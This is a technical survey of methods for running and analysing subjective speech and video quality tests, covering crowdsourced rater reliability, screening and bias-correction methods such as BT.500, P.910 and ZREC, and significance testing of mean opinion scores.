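Some of these raters learned to recognise the right answers without judging the picture. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) invited 26 people whose earlier ratings looked suspicious to take a CCR test with four versions of the gold questions. Fifteen of them passed three versions but failed the fourth, in which the researchers had made the degraded video's file larger than the original's. These raters apparently used the file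 data to tell which video was worse.

The researchers then designed gold questions in which the file data did not reveal the answer. In a new test on MTurk, these questions rejected 38.8% of submissions. The remaining raters answered a second, hidden set of gold questions correctly 97.5% of the time. The stricter questions also changed the results for compressed video, here on the CCR scale from −3 to 3:

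| Gold questions | No loss | Light compression | Stronger compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | −1.60 | −1.62 |
| Old | −0.02 | −1.92 | −2.01 |
| New | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.19 |

In theory, the light compression should be invisible. It scored close to "worse" with the old questions and "about the same" with the new ones. A confidence interval would not have revealed the problem, because the misleading scores had intervals of only about ±0.1.

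Rejections also affect the budget. To end up with 128 valid submissions, the company would have to collect about 144 if 11% failed, as in the toolkit's speech test, and about 209 if 38.8% failed.

Remote desktops are another source of error. Some people abroad connect to a computer in the United States to qualify for tasks there. The connection compresses the video again before they see it and may make it stutter. Over six months, Naderi and Cutler detected such a connection at least once for 68% of 1,834 supposedly American MTurk raters. In a similar study on Prolific, the figure was 3% of 3,180 raters. Remote-desktop users overlooked even severe freezing in the videos, and their ratings differed significantly from other people's for six of seven levels of blur.

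When the researchers excluded remote-desktop users, scores from the two platforms agreed well. They ran the same test five times on each platform, and scores for the conditions correlated at 0.99 between runs on the same platform and at 0.96 between platforms. Prolific raters still gave frozen videos significantly lower scores than raters on the other platform did, and the researchers do not know why.

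Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate. For *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025) gave the same MUSHRA test to in-house experts and to raters on MTurk and Prolific, then repeated the online tests months later. All groups ranked the codecs in the same order. The two MTurk runs correlated with each other at 0.99, but with the experts at only 0.89 and 0.90. The Prolific runs correlated with the experts at 0.95, and their average scores were also closer to the experts' averages. Stable results required about 15 responses per recording on Prolific, compared with 25 on MTurk. The experts gave only four to six ratings per recording, so their scores were not exact either.

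### Answers from AI tools

Some online workers use chatbots to answer studies. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a survey about drones and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not be certain who had used AI. Nobody in the survey used an AI agent that operates the browser by itself.

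Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use more directly. They compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly users, with the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

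About half of the affected submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, so AI use isn't limited to written text. Researchers approved 99.6% of affected submissions, including all 60 known cases in which the instructions had prohibited AI. The true rate of AI use may be higher, because the study did not cover other chatbots, which most of these workers also used.

Neither study measured how often people use AI in listening or video tests. AI use in a small test could also exceed the 1% average, since a single worker who relies on AI may complete many tasks. In the MTurk speech test by Naderi and colleagues, the average rater contributed about 147 ratings.

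### When a laboratory is still needed

Even with honest raters, the experimenter does not know how loud the speech is at the ear or how well the headphones reproduce it. In the MTurk speech test, online and laboratory ratings still differed in only one condition, speech made 20 decibels quieter, which online raters scored lower. Naderi and colleagues suggest this is because online raters set their own volume, whereas the laboratory fixed it. A company testing how a codec handles quiet speech should therefore use a laboratory.

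Speech limited to the frequency range of old telephones can also get different scores online. In Deutsche Telekom's phone-app test, 38% of the conditions with such speech scored significantly lower than in the laboratory. Noise, playback through a phone and inexperienced raters are possible causes.

ITU-T does not expect crowdsourcing to replace laboratory tests, and warns that results from the two will differ to some extent. P.808 does not cover conversation tests. Lechler and colleagues also think expert listeners will still be needed for certification, where laboratories must be able to compare absolute scores.

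## Screening raters and correcting their biases

Careless raters can pass every check during a test, and a software fault can attach honest ratings to the wrong clips. Analysts therefore also check the ratings afterwards for unusual raters. They can exclude a rater, correct for how generously a rater scores, or give an erratic rater less weight.

Laboratories exclude some people before the session. ITU (2023) tells them to check television viewers' eyesight with a letter chart and their colour vision with special plates. These checks do not depend on anyone's opinion of the videos, but screening after the test has no independent standard because it compares each rater with the rest of the group.

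A small example shows how the methods differ. Four raters judge three clips:

| Rater | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| MOS | 3.50 | 3.25 | 2.25 |

Raters A, B and C rank the clips in the same order, with the same gaps between scores, but B always scores one point higher than A, and C one point lower. Rater D ranks clip 1 last, while the others rank it first.

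### Rejecting raters with many outlying scores

The oldest rule in BT.500, ITU's television standard, counts how often a rater is far from the group's mean. It uses the kurtosis of the ratings, which is high when a few ratings lie far from the rest:

kurtosis = average of (rating − mean)⁴ / (average of (rating − mean)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The analyst then takes these steps:

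1. For each clip, calculate the mean, the standard deviation and the kurtosis of the ratings.
2. If the kurtosis is between 2 and 4, set limits two standard deviations above and below the mean. Otherwise, set them at √20, or about 4.47, standard deviations.
3. For each rater, count the ratings at or above the upper limit (P) and those at or below the lower limit (Q).
4. Reject the rater if P + Q is at least 5% of their ratings and |P − Q| / (P + Q) is less than 0.3.

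Suppose a rater judges 100 clips and ten of the ratings are outliers. If six are too high and four too low, the last ratio is 0.2 and the analyst rejects the rater. If all ten are too high, the ratio is 1 and the rater stays. The condition on this ratio makes the rule unlikely to discard people who score consistently higher or lower than others, a risk Pinson (2015) warns about in *Subject Screening*.

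The same condition can stop the rule from rejecting erratic raters. In a public data set from Netflix, a software fault had scrambled the ratings of four of the 26 viewers. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020) applied the rule to this data set in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*. All four viewers had enough outlying scores to be rejected, but one viewer's happened to lie too much on one side, so the rule rejected only three.

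The kurtosis step causes another problem. Suppose 14 of 15 raters give a clip a 4 and one gives it a 1. The kurtosis is about 13, so the wide limits apply, and the lone rating does not count as outlying even though it is 3.6 standard deviations below the mean.

No rating in a group of N can be more than (N − 1)/√N standard deviations from the mean, which is less than 4.47 when N is below 22. But ITU restricts the rule to small groups of non-experts, such as those with fewer than 20 people. In groups that small, no rating can fall outside the wide limits, so an unusual rating counts against a rater only if the other ratings vary enough to keep the kurtosis between 2 and 4. With the four raters in the example, no rating can be even two standard deviations from the mean, so the rule keeps D.

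ITU also says analysts should apply the rule only once. Removing a rater usually reduces the standard deviation, so a second round could flag raters who passed the first.

### Rejecting raters who disagree with the group

A simpler rule is based on the correlation between each rater's scores and the clips' MOSs. *A Framework for Simulating Subjective Experiments* (Viola and Janowski, 2025) describes the version in P.910, the video standard, in which the analyst discards raters whose correlation is below 0.75, recalculates the MOSs without them and repeats until everyone left is above the threshold.

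In the example, A, B and C each have a correlation of 0.94 with the MOSs, because a constant difference in generosity does not affect correlation. D's correlation is −0.19. Without D, the three MOSs become 4.00, 3.00 and 2.00.

BT.500's version uses the lower of two correlations, the ordinary one and the rank correlation. Its threshold for ACR and DCR is 0.7 or the raters' average correlation minus one standard deviation, whichever is lower. If the correlations average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the threshold is 0.65. When the threshold is below 0.7 and the correlations are roughly normally distributed, the rule removes about a sixth of the raters, even if none were careless.

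Pinson calls such thresholds "essentially educated guesses" and says that new types of experiments may need different ones. The range of quality in the test makes a large difference. If the clips' true qualities have a standard deviation s and a rater's scores scatter randomly around them with a standard deviation v, the rater's correlation with the true qualities should be about

s / √(s² + v²)

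Viola and Janowski estimated from 423 sets of real ratings that v is typically about 0.65. If the clips range from very bad to very good, s may be 1.1, which gives a correlation of 0.86. If the clips are similar and s is 0.4, the same rater's correlation is only 0.52. A threshold of 0.75 would then remove most of the honest raters.

The 2023 edition of P.910 lets analysts screen raters by condition as well as by clip, which helps in this case because it averages each rater's scores across clips. In the company's test of eight codecs, averaging over the four talkers would raise the typical correlation from 0.52 to 0.78, if the scatter is independent between talkers.

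### Subtracting rater bias

A generous rater is no less useful than a strict one for finding out which clip is better. The next method therefore keeps both and removes the difference in generosity. It came into P.910 from P.913. The analyst estimates each rater's bias as

bias = average of (rater's score − clip's MOS)

and subtracts it from all of that rater's scores. In the example, the biases are 0 for A, +1 for B, −1 for C and 0 for D. After the subtraction, A, B and C all have the scores 4, 3 and 2.

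The MOSs remain 3.50, 3.25 and 2.25 because the biases add up to zero when everyone rates every clip. But the standard deviations of the ratings fall from 1.29, 0.96 and 0.96 to 1.00, 0.50 and 0.50, which makes the confidence intervals narrower and differences between clips easier to detect.

These narrower intervals suit comparisons within the test, but they are too narrow for a claim about the MOS itself because they don't account for the chance that another group of raters would be more generous on average.

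If raters judge only part of the material, as many do online, subtracting bias also changes the MOSs. Suppose D did not take part, B skipped clip 3 and C skipped clip 1:

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | – |
| C | – | 2 | 1 |
| Plain MOS | 4.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| After subtracting bias once | 4.13 | 3.00 | 1.88 |
| After many repetitions | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

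The plain MOS exaggerates the difference between clips 1 and 3, because the generous rater judged only the better of the two and the strict rater only the worse. Subtracting the estimated biases once removes most of the error. Some remains because the estimates are based on the distorted MOSs. Repeating the calculation with the improved scores removes the rest, but the P.913 method does the calculation only once.

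### Weighting raters by their consistency

Rejection treats a rater as either fully reliable or worthless. Li and colleagues proposed giving every rater a weight instead. They assume that each rating consists of three parts:

rating = true quality + rater bias + inconsistency × noise

In symbols,

u_ij = q_j + b_i + v_i × x

where u_ij is rater i's score for clip j, q_j is the clip's true quality, b_i is the rater's bias and v_i is the rater's inconsistency. The noise x is a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

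The analyst looks for the qualities, biases and inconsistencies that make the observed ratings most probable. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of this probability is the sum, over all ratings, of

−log v_i − (u_ij − q_j − b_i)² / (2v_i²)

To find the best value for q_j, one sets the derivative with respect to q_j to zero:

sum over raters of (u_ij − q_j − b_i) / v_i² = 0

Solving for q_j gives a weighted mean of the bias-subtracted ratings, in which each rater has the weight 1/v_i²:

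q_j = [sum of (u_ij − b_i) / v_i²] / [sum of 1 / v_i²]

A rater who is twice as inconsistent as another therefore has a quarter of the weight. The same procedure gives the best b_i as the average of (u_ij − q_j) over the rater's clips, and the best v_i as the standard deviation of the rater's scores after subtracting quality and bias.

Each formula needs the results of the others, so Li and colleagues calculate them in turn:

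1. Start with the plain MOSs as the qualities, and calculate each rater's bias.
2. Subtract quality and bias from every rating. The remainders are the residuals, and their standard deviation for each rater is that rater's inconsistency.
3. Recalculate the qualities as weighted means.
4. Recalculate the biases from the new qualities.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the qualities hardly change.

The model would fit the ratings equally well if every quality estimate were one point higher and every rater's bias one point lower. Li and colleagues therefore require the biases to average zero, which assumes that the raters as a group are neither generous nor strict.

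In the example, the first pass gives these weights:

| Rater | Residuals | Inconsistency | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 0.50, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.35 | 8.00 |
| D | −1.50, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.89 |

The new quality of clip 1 is

(3 × 8 × 4 + 0.89 × 2) / (3 × 8 + 0.89) = 3.93

The other two clips score 3.04 and 2.04. D still has some influence, but each of the other raters counts nine times as much.

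The calculation should stop here. In a second pass, A, B and C would each count 729 times as much as D, and in a third about 4.8 million times. These three raters agree perfectly once their biases are removed, so as the scores approach 4, 3 and 2, the raters' residuals shrink towards zero and their weights grow without limit. The term −log v_i also grows without limit, so no set of values makes the ratings most probable. Real raters who judge dozens of clips don't agree perfectly, and the calculation normally settles. It took between 10 and 20 passes in 21 of the 22 data sets that Li and colleagues tried.

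ITU added the method to P.913 in 2021 and later to P.910 and BT.500. BT.500 calls it "soft rejection" and recommends it for difficult conditions such as crowdsourcing and tests in several laboratories. It also suggests using raters' estimated inconsistencies to decide whom to invite to future tests.

Two formulas in the printed BT.500 appear to be misprinted, so it is safer to use Li and colleagues' versions. The formula for inconsistency uses the ratings where Li and colleagues use the residuals. The steps for the confidence interval divide by √N twice, which would make the interval for 24 raters almost five times too narrow.

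### Performance on real ratings

Li and colleagues compared the methods on 22 public data sets. These are the widths of the 95% confidence intervals, averaged over the data sets:

| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| Plain MOS | 0.65 |
| BT.500 rejection | 0.66 |
| Bias subtraction, then BT.500 rejection | 0.59 |
| Consistency-weighted MOS | 0.54 |

BT.500 rejection narrowed the confidence intervals in only one data set, the one with the scrambled Netflix ratings. It widened them in 13, because it removed ratings without reducing the scatter enough to compensate. Subtracting the raters' biases accounts for about half of the weighted method's advantage over the plain MOS.

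A narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true value as often as it should. To check this, Li and colleagues simulated ratings from their own model, using the rater characteristics estimated from each data set. The intervals contained the true quality about 93 or 94% of the time in most cases, but only 68% of the time in one data set. The plain MOS had unusually wide intervals there, which suggests that there were few raters. The method can then give most of the weight to people who agree by chance, as in the example. A more cautious formula, which measures the scatter separately for each clip, raised the 68% to 88%.

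In ordinary laboratory tests, the methods produced almost the same scores. They differed more in a small crowdsourced pre-test at Netflix, with about 20 ratings per clip. In the full test, with about 290 ratings per clip, Li and colleagues compared scores from a random 10% of the ratings with scores from all of them. The weighted method's scores changed least, followed by those from bias subtraction and then BT.500 rejection. The weighted method also gave the best agreement between laboratories in an older television study. Stable scores can still be wrong, though, and nobody knew the true quality of these videos.

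The weighting helps only if some raters are less reliable than others. In Li and Bampis (2016), *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, an earlier version of the model showed no advantage when random errors affected all raters equally. That version also estimated how hard each scene was to judge, and by its estimates the most ambiguous scene in the Netflix data was one with a fountain and a toddler. Li and colleagues dropped the scene estimates in 2020 to make the calculation faster and more stable.

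Zhu, Ak and colleagues, in *ZREC*, take ambiguity into account without repeated passes. They first express each rating as the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the clip's MOS:

z_ij = (u_ij − MOS_j) / s_j

Here s_j is the standard deviation of all ratings of clip j, so a one-point disagreement counts for more on a clip that other raters agree about than on one they disagree about. A rater's bias is the mean of their z-scores, and their inconsistency is the standard deviation of those z-scores. The analyst converts the bias back to the original scale, subtracts it and calculates a weighted mean as before. Standardising each rater's own scores, which is common in translation evaluation, is a different procedure and loses the original scale.

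Zhu and colleagues tested the method on the Netflix data. They also drew half of the raters at random 1,000 times and counted how often the resulting scores fell within the confidence interval:

| Method | Average width of interval | Scores within interval |
|---|---|---|
| BT.500 rejection | 0.52 | 56% |
| Bias subtraction | 0.50 | 91% |
| Consistency-weighted MOS | 0.44 | 89% |
| ZREC | 0.42 | 88% |

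ZREC had the narrowest intervals, but they contained slightly fewer of the scores than those of the two methods above it in the table. The pattern was similar in a second data set, where 20 people had searched for the point at which compression became visible. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the narrower intervals would allow tests with fewer raters. The evidence for this is weak, because the intervals may be narrower partly by understating the uncertainty. ZREC's clearer advantage is that it always reaches an answer, whereas Li and Bampis's older method failed to do so on the second data set.

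### Performance with simulated outliers

With real ratings, nobody knows which raters an ideal method would reject. Viola and Janowski therefore simulated laboratory tests in which 24 people rated 160 videos, made by compressing 16 scenes with each of two codecs at five levels. They gave the simulated raters realistic biases and inconsistencies, then shuffled some raters' scores among the videos.

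P.910's correlation rule found all the completely scrambled raters, even when they were in the majority. BT.500's rule had only about a 90% chance of finding a single scrambled rater, even in a version of the simulation with extremely precise raters. With 17 scrambled raters it found none, because their scores made the standard deviation so large that nobody stood out. Both rules rarely rejected a normal rater.

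When the ratings from ten of the 24 raters were completely scrambled, the MOSs typically differed from the true quality by 0.52 points without screening and by 0.27 points with BT.500 rejection. Correlation screening and the consistency-weighted MOS were both more accurate than BT.500 rejection.

Viola and Janowski also measured how often a statistical test found a real difference between the codecs. They chose one difference that a test without outliers should detect about 80% of the time, and a larger one that it should detect 99% of the time:

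| Raters and screening | Smaller difference detected | Larger difference detected |
|---|---|---|
| No scrambled raters | 78% | 98% |
| Ten scrambled, no screening | 20% | 33% |
| Ten scrambled, BT.500 rejection | 36% | 61% |
| Ten scrambled, correlation screening | 60% | 88% |

Correlation screening reached 60% rather than the original 78% because removing ten raters left only 14, and 14 good raters alone would reach about 60%. The comparison excludes the consistency-weighted MOS because it changes the means but not the individual ratings, which are required for the statistical test.

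Viola and Janowski advise researchers to replace BT.500's kurtosis rule with one of the P.910 methods. The case against the kurtosis rule is strong, because a screening method should easily recognise completely scrambled ratings. The simulation is weaker evidence of how the other two methods compare. Scrambled scores have almost no correlation with the MOSs, which makes them easy for correlation screening to detect, and the simulated ratings came from the same model that the consistency-weighted MOS assumes.

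Tiotsop, Servetti and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Subject Scoring Behaviors in Subjective Experiments Based on a Discrete*, quality scale, tried subtler kinds of odd behaviour. They took the most accurate viewer in the Netflix data and altered this person's ratings to create artificial raters. They added these to the real group and repeated the random alterations 30 times:

| Artificial rater | Rejected by BT.500 (of 30) |
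|---|---|
| Nearly always chooses "fair" | 0 |
| Uses only "poor" and "good" most of the time | 0 |
| Avoids "poor" and "good" most of the time | 0 |
| Uses only "bad" and "excellent" most of the time | 24 |
| Reverses the scale | 21 |
| Chooses at random most of the time | 17 |

The consistency-weighted method identified both the random rater and the one who reversed the scale as very inconsistent, but could not distinguish between them. This matters because an analyst can correct reversed ratings by subtracting each from 6, whereas random ratings contain no information to recover.

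Tiotsop and colleagues also replaced some real ratings with random numbers. When only half of the raters had such errors, the consistency-weighted MOS and ZREC came closer to the original MOSs than the plain mean or BT.500 rejection did. When all raters had them, these two methods had little or no advantage on some data, in line with Li and Bampis's result. A new method by Tiotsop and colleagues, which gives less weight to scores that few raters chose for a clip, did best in nearly all cases. They had tuned the strength of this weighting experimentally so that the method would beat the others, which makes the comparison less convincing.

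### Error or minority opinion

Rater D in the example may have clicked carelessly, or may dislike something in clip 1 that the others tolerate, such as a flicker or a metallic voice. The ratings look the same in both cases. If a quarter of the population shares D's reaction, the population's mean for clip 1 is 3.5. The plain MOS is then right, and the methods that produce 3.93 or 4.00 overstate the clip's quality.

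According to Pinson, many psychologists object to discarding any rater who understood the task and could do it. They would exclude someone who reversed the scale, rated the story instead of the picture quality, or gave every clip the same score. They would treat any difference in scoring that the experimenter cannot explain as genuine. Discarding raters can also look like an attempt to make the data fit a hypothesis.

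Supporters of screening reply that errors are common and that a mean that includes random clicks doesn't represent anyone's opinion. Viola and Janowski's results show how much such clicks can hide. Pinson says the aim is to keep only raters who can detect very small differences and rate consistently. That suits a laboratory that wants a sensitive comparison of codecs. It suits a company that wants to know what its customers think less well, because some customers miss small differences or judge inconsistently.

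Weighting keeps every rater in the data, but it can still remove most of a rater's influence. In the example, D's share of the result falls from 25% to under 4% in a single pass. Li and Bampis accept that raters are "entitled" to their own opinions, but their model allows for only one kind of legitimate disagreement, a constant tendency to score high or low. Disagreement about particular clips counts as inconsistency, so D would be classified as inconsistent even after giving the same three scores in ten separate sessions.

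Tiotsop and colleagues go further by assuming that accurate ratings cluster together and that rare ones are probably errors. This assumption mostly held in their random-error experiments because they had added the errors themselves and treated the original MOSs as correct. None of these research teams simulated a minority of raters who shared a different taste, so their results cannot show how many genuine opinions the methods would suppress.

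Experimenters can reduce the risk by analysing the data with and without screening, reporting any conclusion that changes, and giving the exact reason for each exclusion, as Pinson suggests. BT.500 requires analysts who remove someone under its rule to report both the original and the adjusted means. For ACR tests, Pinson also suggests that a very low correlation threshold, such as 0.30, would probably remove only people who had misunderstood the task. It is best to choose the threshold before seeing how it affects the ranking.

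Repeating clips tests a rater's reliability better than comparing their ratings with the majority's, because someone who gives the same unusual ratings twice probably means them, unless they merely remember their first answers. Gold questions, which crowdsourced tests already use, also help because they compare raters with a known answer.

Even without screening, a small test gives little information about a small minority. If one person in 20 is bothered by a certain flicker, there is a 29% chance that a group of 24 includes no such person. And if these people give a clip a 2 where everyone else gives it a 4, they lower its MOS by only 0.1. A company that wants to find such customers needs a much larger group, and has to look at the distribution of the ratings as well as their mean.

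## Computing, testing and reporting the scores

After screening, the analyst averages the ratings. In the company's test, each recording's MOS is the mean of eight ratings, and each codec's MOS is the mean of the 128 ratings of its 16 recordings.

Averaging the 16 recording MOSs would give the same result for the codec, because each recording has the same number of ratings. Online tests often end with unequal numbers of ratings per recording. If one recording averages 4.0 over 12 ratings and another averages 3.0 over four, the pooled mean is 3.75, but the mean of the two recording MOSs is 3.5. The second figure usually describes the codec better, since a recording shouldn't count three times as much just because more people rated it.

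### Why the ratings are not independent

The usual standard error, s / √N, treats every rating as a separate piece of evidence. But the 128 ratings of a codec come from only 32 people, and a generous rater raises all four of their ratings. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of ratings per person and r is the share of the variance due to differences between raters. With a standard deviation of 0.34 for rater bias and 0.8 for all ratings, r is 0.34² / 0.8² = 0.18, and the design effect is 1.54. The 128 ratings are therefore equivalent to about 83 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval widens from ±0.14 to ±0.17.

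The same talkers also recur across ratings. Suppose the codec's quality varies from talker to talker with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the company wants to make a claim about talkers in general. With only four talkers, the confidence interval grows to at least ±0.34. Recruiting more raters would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of talkers.

Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023), in *MOS vs. AB*, measured the effect of letting the same rater score more than one clip in tests at Google. They reran crowdsourced tests of synthetic speech first run no more than about a year earlier. Each MOS test covered a single system, with about 1,000 clips and one rating per clip. The usual formula predicts that the MOS would change by 0.024 points on average between the two runs. It changed by 0.068, or 2.8 times as much, so the 1,000 ratings were about as informative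 as 120 independent ones.

The cluster bootstrap predicted the change almost exactly, at 0.069. This method draws raters at random, possibly the same one several times, keeps all the ratings each one gave, and calculates the mean. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the standard deviation of the means as the standard error. When Camp and colleagues shuffled the ratings among the raters, the standard error fell back to nearly the value for independent ratings, which showed that the raters had caused the increase.

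### Whether labels can be averaged

If the labels are not evenly spaced, the mean can rank the wrong codec first. Suppose 60% of raters call codec A "good" and 40% call it "poor", while everyone calls codec B "fair". A has the higher MOS, 3.2 compared with 3.0. If "fair" were worth 3.3 instead of 3, the same ratings would give B the higher score.

For this reason, Rosenberg and Ramabhadran (2017), in *Bias and Statistical Significance in Evaluating Speech Synthesis with Mean Opinion Scores*, recommend significance tests that do not assume a particular distribution of ratings. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, give reviewers the same advice and also treat MUSHRA ratings as ordered categories.

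Camp and colleagues defend the mean, pointing out that many statisticians dispute the objection, that common tests still work reasonably well when their assumptions fail, and that a strict ban on averaging would also rule out the confidence intervals that P.800 recommends. *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages* (2026) supports the practical side of this defence, as its analysis gave the same significance decisions after a transformation that stretched both ends of the scale.

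A test can be robust in this sense, producing few false alarms, even if the step from 1.5 to 2.0 doesn't matter as much to people as the step from 4.0 to 4.5. Analysts can often rank two codecs without settling whether these steps are equal. If codec A has at least as large a share of ratings as codec B at "excellent", at "good or better", at "fair or better" and at "poor or better", no spacing of the labels can put B ahead. In the example above, the ranking depends on the spacing because A leads at "good or better" but B leads at "fair or better".

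A mean can also hide disagreement. These two sets of ratings come from Nawała, Janowski and colleagues (2020), in *Describing Subjective Experiment Consistency by p-Value P–P Plot*:

| | Bad | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised example | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Image from a real test | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2.5 |

In the first row, every rater chooses "poor" or "fair". In the second, more than a third choose "good", a quarter choose "bad", and nobody chooses "fair", although the mean lies halfway between "poor" and "fair". A company might accept the first result for a cheap service but investigate the second.

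Publishing the full distribution avoids this loss of information. A shorter alternative is to report the share of ratings that are "good" or better, which is 0% in the first row and 38% in the second. This share does not depend on the spacing of the labels, but it treats "fair" and "bad" alike and is imprecise in small tests. For example, if 60% of 24 raters choose "good" or better, the 95% confidence interval is about ±20 percentage points.

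Ordinal regression uses all five labels without assuming equal steps. It treats each rater's impression as a point on a continuous scale, with four cut points between the labels:

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(c_k − q)

Here q is the condition's quality, c_k is the cut point above label k, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The computer estimates the cut points from the ratings. If the cut point between "fair" and "good" is 1.0, 31% of raters give "good" or better to a codec with a quality of 0.5, and 50% do so for one with a quality of 1.0. The simple version assumes that the cut points and the scatter are the same for every codec, so it would fit the divided image badly. Its quality values are also harder than a MOS to explain to a manager.

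### Which significance test to use

When an analyst compares two codecs, the simplest way to deal with repeated ratings is to average each rater's scores for each codec first, so that every rater contributes one value per codec. Here are six raters' averages over four talkers:

| Rater | Codec A | Codec B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
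| 4 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 3.75 | 3.25 | 0.50 |

The paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.22, so t = 0.50 / (0.22 / √6) ≈ 5.5. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the codecs were equally good, is about 0.003.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. All six differences favour A. If each were equally likely to favour either codec, the probability that all six favoured the same one would be 2 / 2⁶, so the p-value is 0.031.

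The Mann-Whitney test compares every score for A with every score for B. A is higher in 24 of the 36 pairs and equal in one, which gives a p-value of about 0.3. The test does not detect the difference because it does not account for which scores came from the same person, so the variation between generous and strict raters obscures A's consistent advantage. It is suitable for two separate groups of raters, but not for these data. *An empirical approach to the relationship between emotion and music production quality* (2018) uses the Wilcoxon test to compare two mixes that the same listeners heard, and the Mann-Whitney test to compare listeners with different levels of critical listening skill.

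Cooper and colleagues recommend both rank tests because ratings are ordinal. The Wilcoxon test only partly accounts for this, because it ranks the differences between ratings and so assumes that their sizes are comparable. For example, it treats a drop from "excellent" to "good" the same as a drop from "poor" to "bad". The sign test avoids this assumption by counting only how many raters preferred each codec, but it usually detects fewer differences between codecs.

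Small groups also limit rank tests. With six raters, a Wilcoxon test can never produce a p-value below 0.031. The company compares 28 pairs of codecs, so the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0018, which is possible only with at least 11 raters. Cooper and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real differences, and suggest first running one test that covers all the factors and then comparing pairs.

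*Subjective quality evaluation of personalized own voice reconstruction systems* (2025) follows this order. The researchers averaged the MUSHRA ratings over sentences and types of noise and found that many scores clustered at both ends of the scale. They therefore used the Friedman test, which compares several conditions rated by the same people, and then Wilcoxon tests with a Bonferroni correction. They left out the hidden reference.

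Averaging over clips has a cost, because the test then shows only whether other raters would agree, not whether the result would hold for other clips. A linear mixed-effects model can account for both:

rating = mean for the condition + rater effect + clip effect + remaining scatter

The model treats the raters and clips as random samples from larger populations and estimates how much each group varies. It can also handle missing ratings, which are common in online tests.

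*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Participants rated the output of two systems that adjust sound in response to written requests, giving 660 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers replaced a simple paired test with a mixed model and found these variances:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
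| Rater | 0.281 | 21% |
| Request | 0.247 | 19% |
| Remaining scatter | 0.787 | 60% |

The baseline system's mean was 2.92, with a standard error of 0.19. Treating its 330 ratings as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.06, a third as large. The comparison between the two systems is more precise than either mean because the rater and request effects cancel.

Differences in raters' generosity cancel only if each rater is equally generous to both systems. If some people particularly dislike one codec's metallic sound, the model needs a separate effect for each combination of rater and codec, or it will understate the uncertainty of the difference. Small tests may not provide enough data to fit such a model. In *Absolute Quality Ratings of Speech Enhancement Systems by Listeners of Different Ages*, the researchers tried to let each listener respond differently to each condition,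 but the data could not support the extra estimates, so they went back to the simpler model.

| Test | When it is valid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The same raters judged both conditions; one difference per rater; differences roughly normal, or many raters | Extreme differences can distort it in a small group |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | The same raters judged both conditions; one difference per rater, spread symmetrically around the centre | Cannot give very small p-values with few raters |
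| Mann-Whitney | Separate groups of raters; one value per rater | Compares which scores tend to be higher, not the means |
| Mixed model | Raters and clips both repeat, and there are enough of each to estimate their variation | Results depend on which effects the analyst includes |

A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few raters to detect one, so it does not prove that two codecs are equally good. To show that they are, the company should decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, such as 0.2 points. By that standard, the codecs are equivalent if the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.15, but the result is inconclusive if it runs from −0.3 to 0.4.

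### Checking the consistency of an experiment

All these tests assume that the ratings mean something. Screening looks for unreliable raters, but Nawała and colleagues developed a check for the experiment as a whole. They assume that ratings of an ordinary clip cluster around its true quality, with some scatter, and describe this pattern with a distribution that has one number for the quality and another for the scatter. The check has three steps:

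1. For each clip, find the distribution of this kind that best fits the ratings.
2. Calculate a p-value for the fit. A low value means that ratings this irregular would rarely come from the fitted distribution.
3. Count how many clips have low p-values, and compare this with the number that chance would produce.

Even in a sound experiment, some clips will have low p-values. An experiment with n clips counts as inconsistent if the share of p-values below a chosen level α is greater than

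α + 1.64 × √(α(1 − α) / n)

With 160 clips and α = 0.2, chance alone should give up to 32 clips with p-values below 0.2. The formula sets the limit at 25.2%, so the analyst should investigate if 41 or more clips have p-values below 0.2. Plotting the observed share for every α shows whether the result depends on the level chosen.

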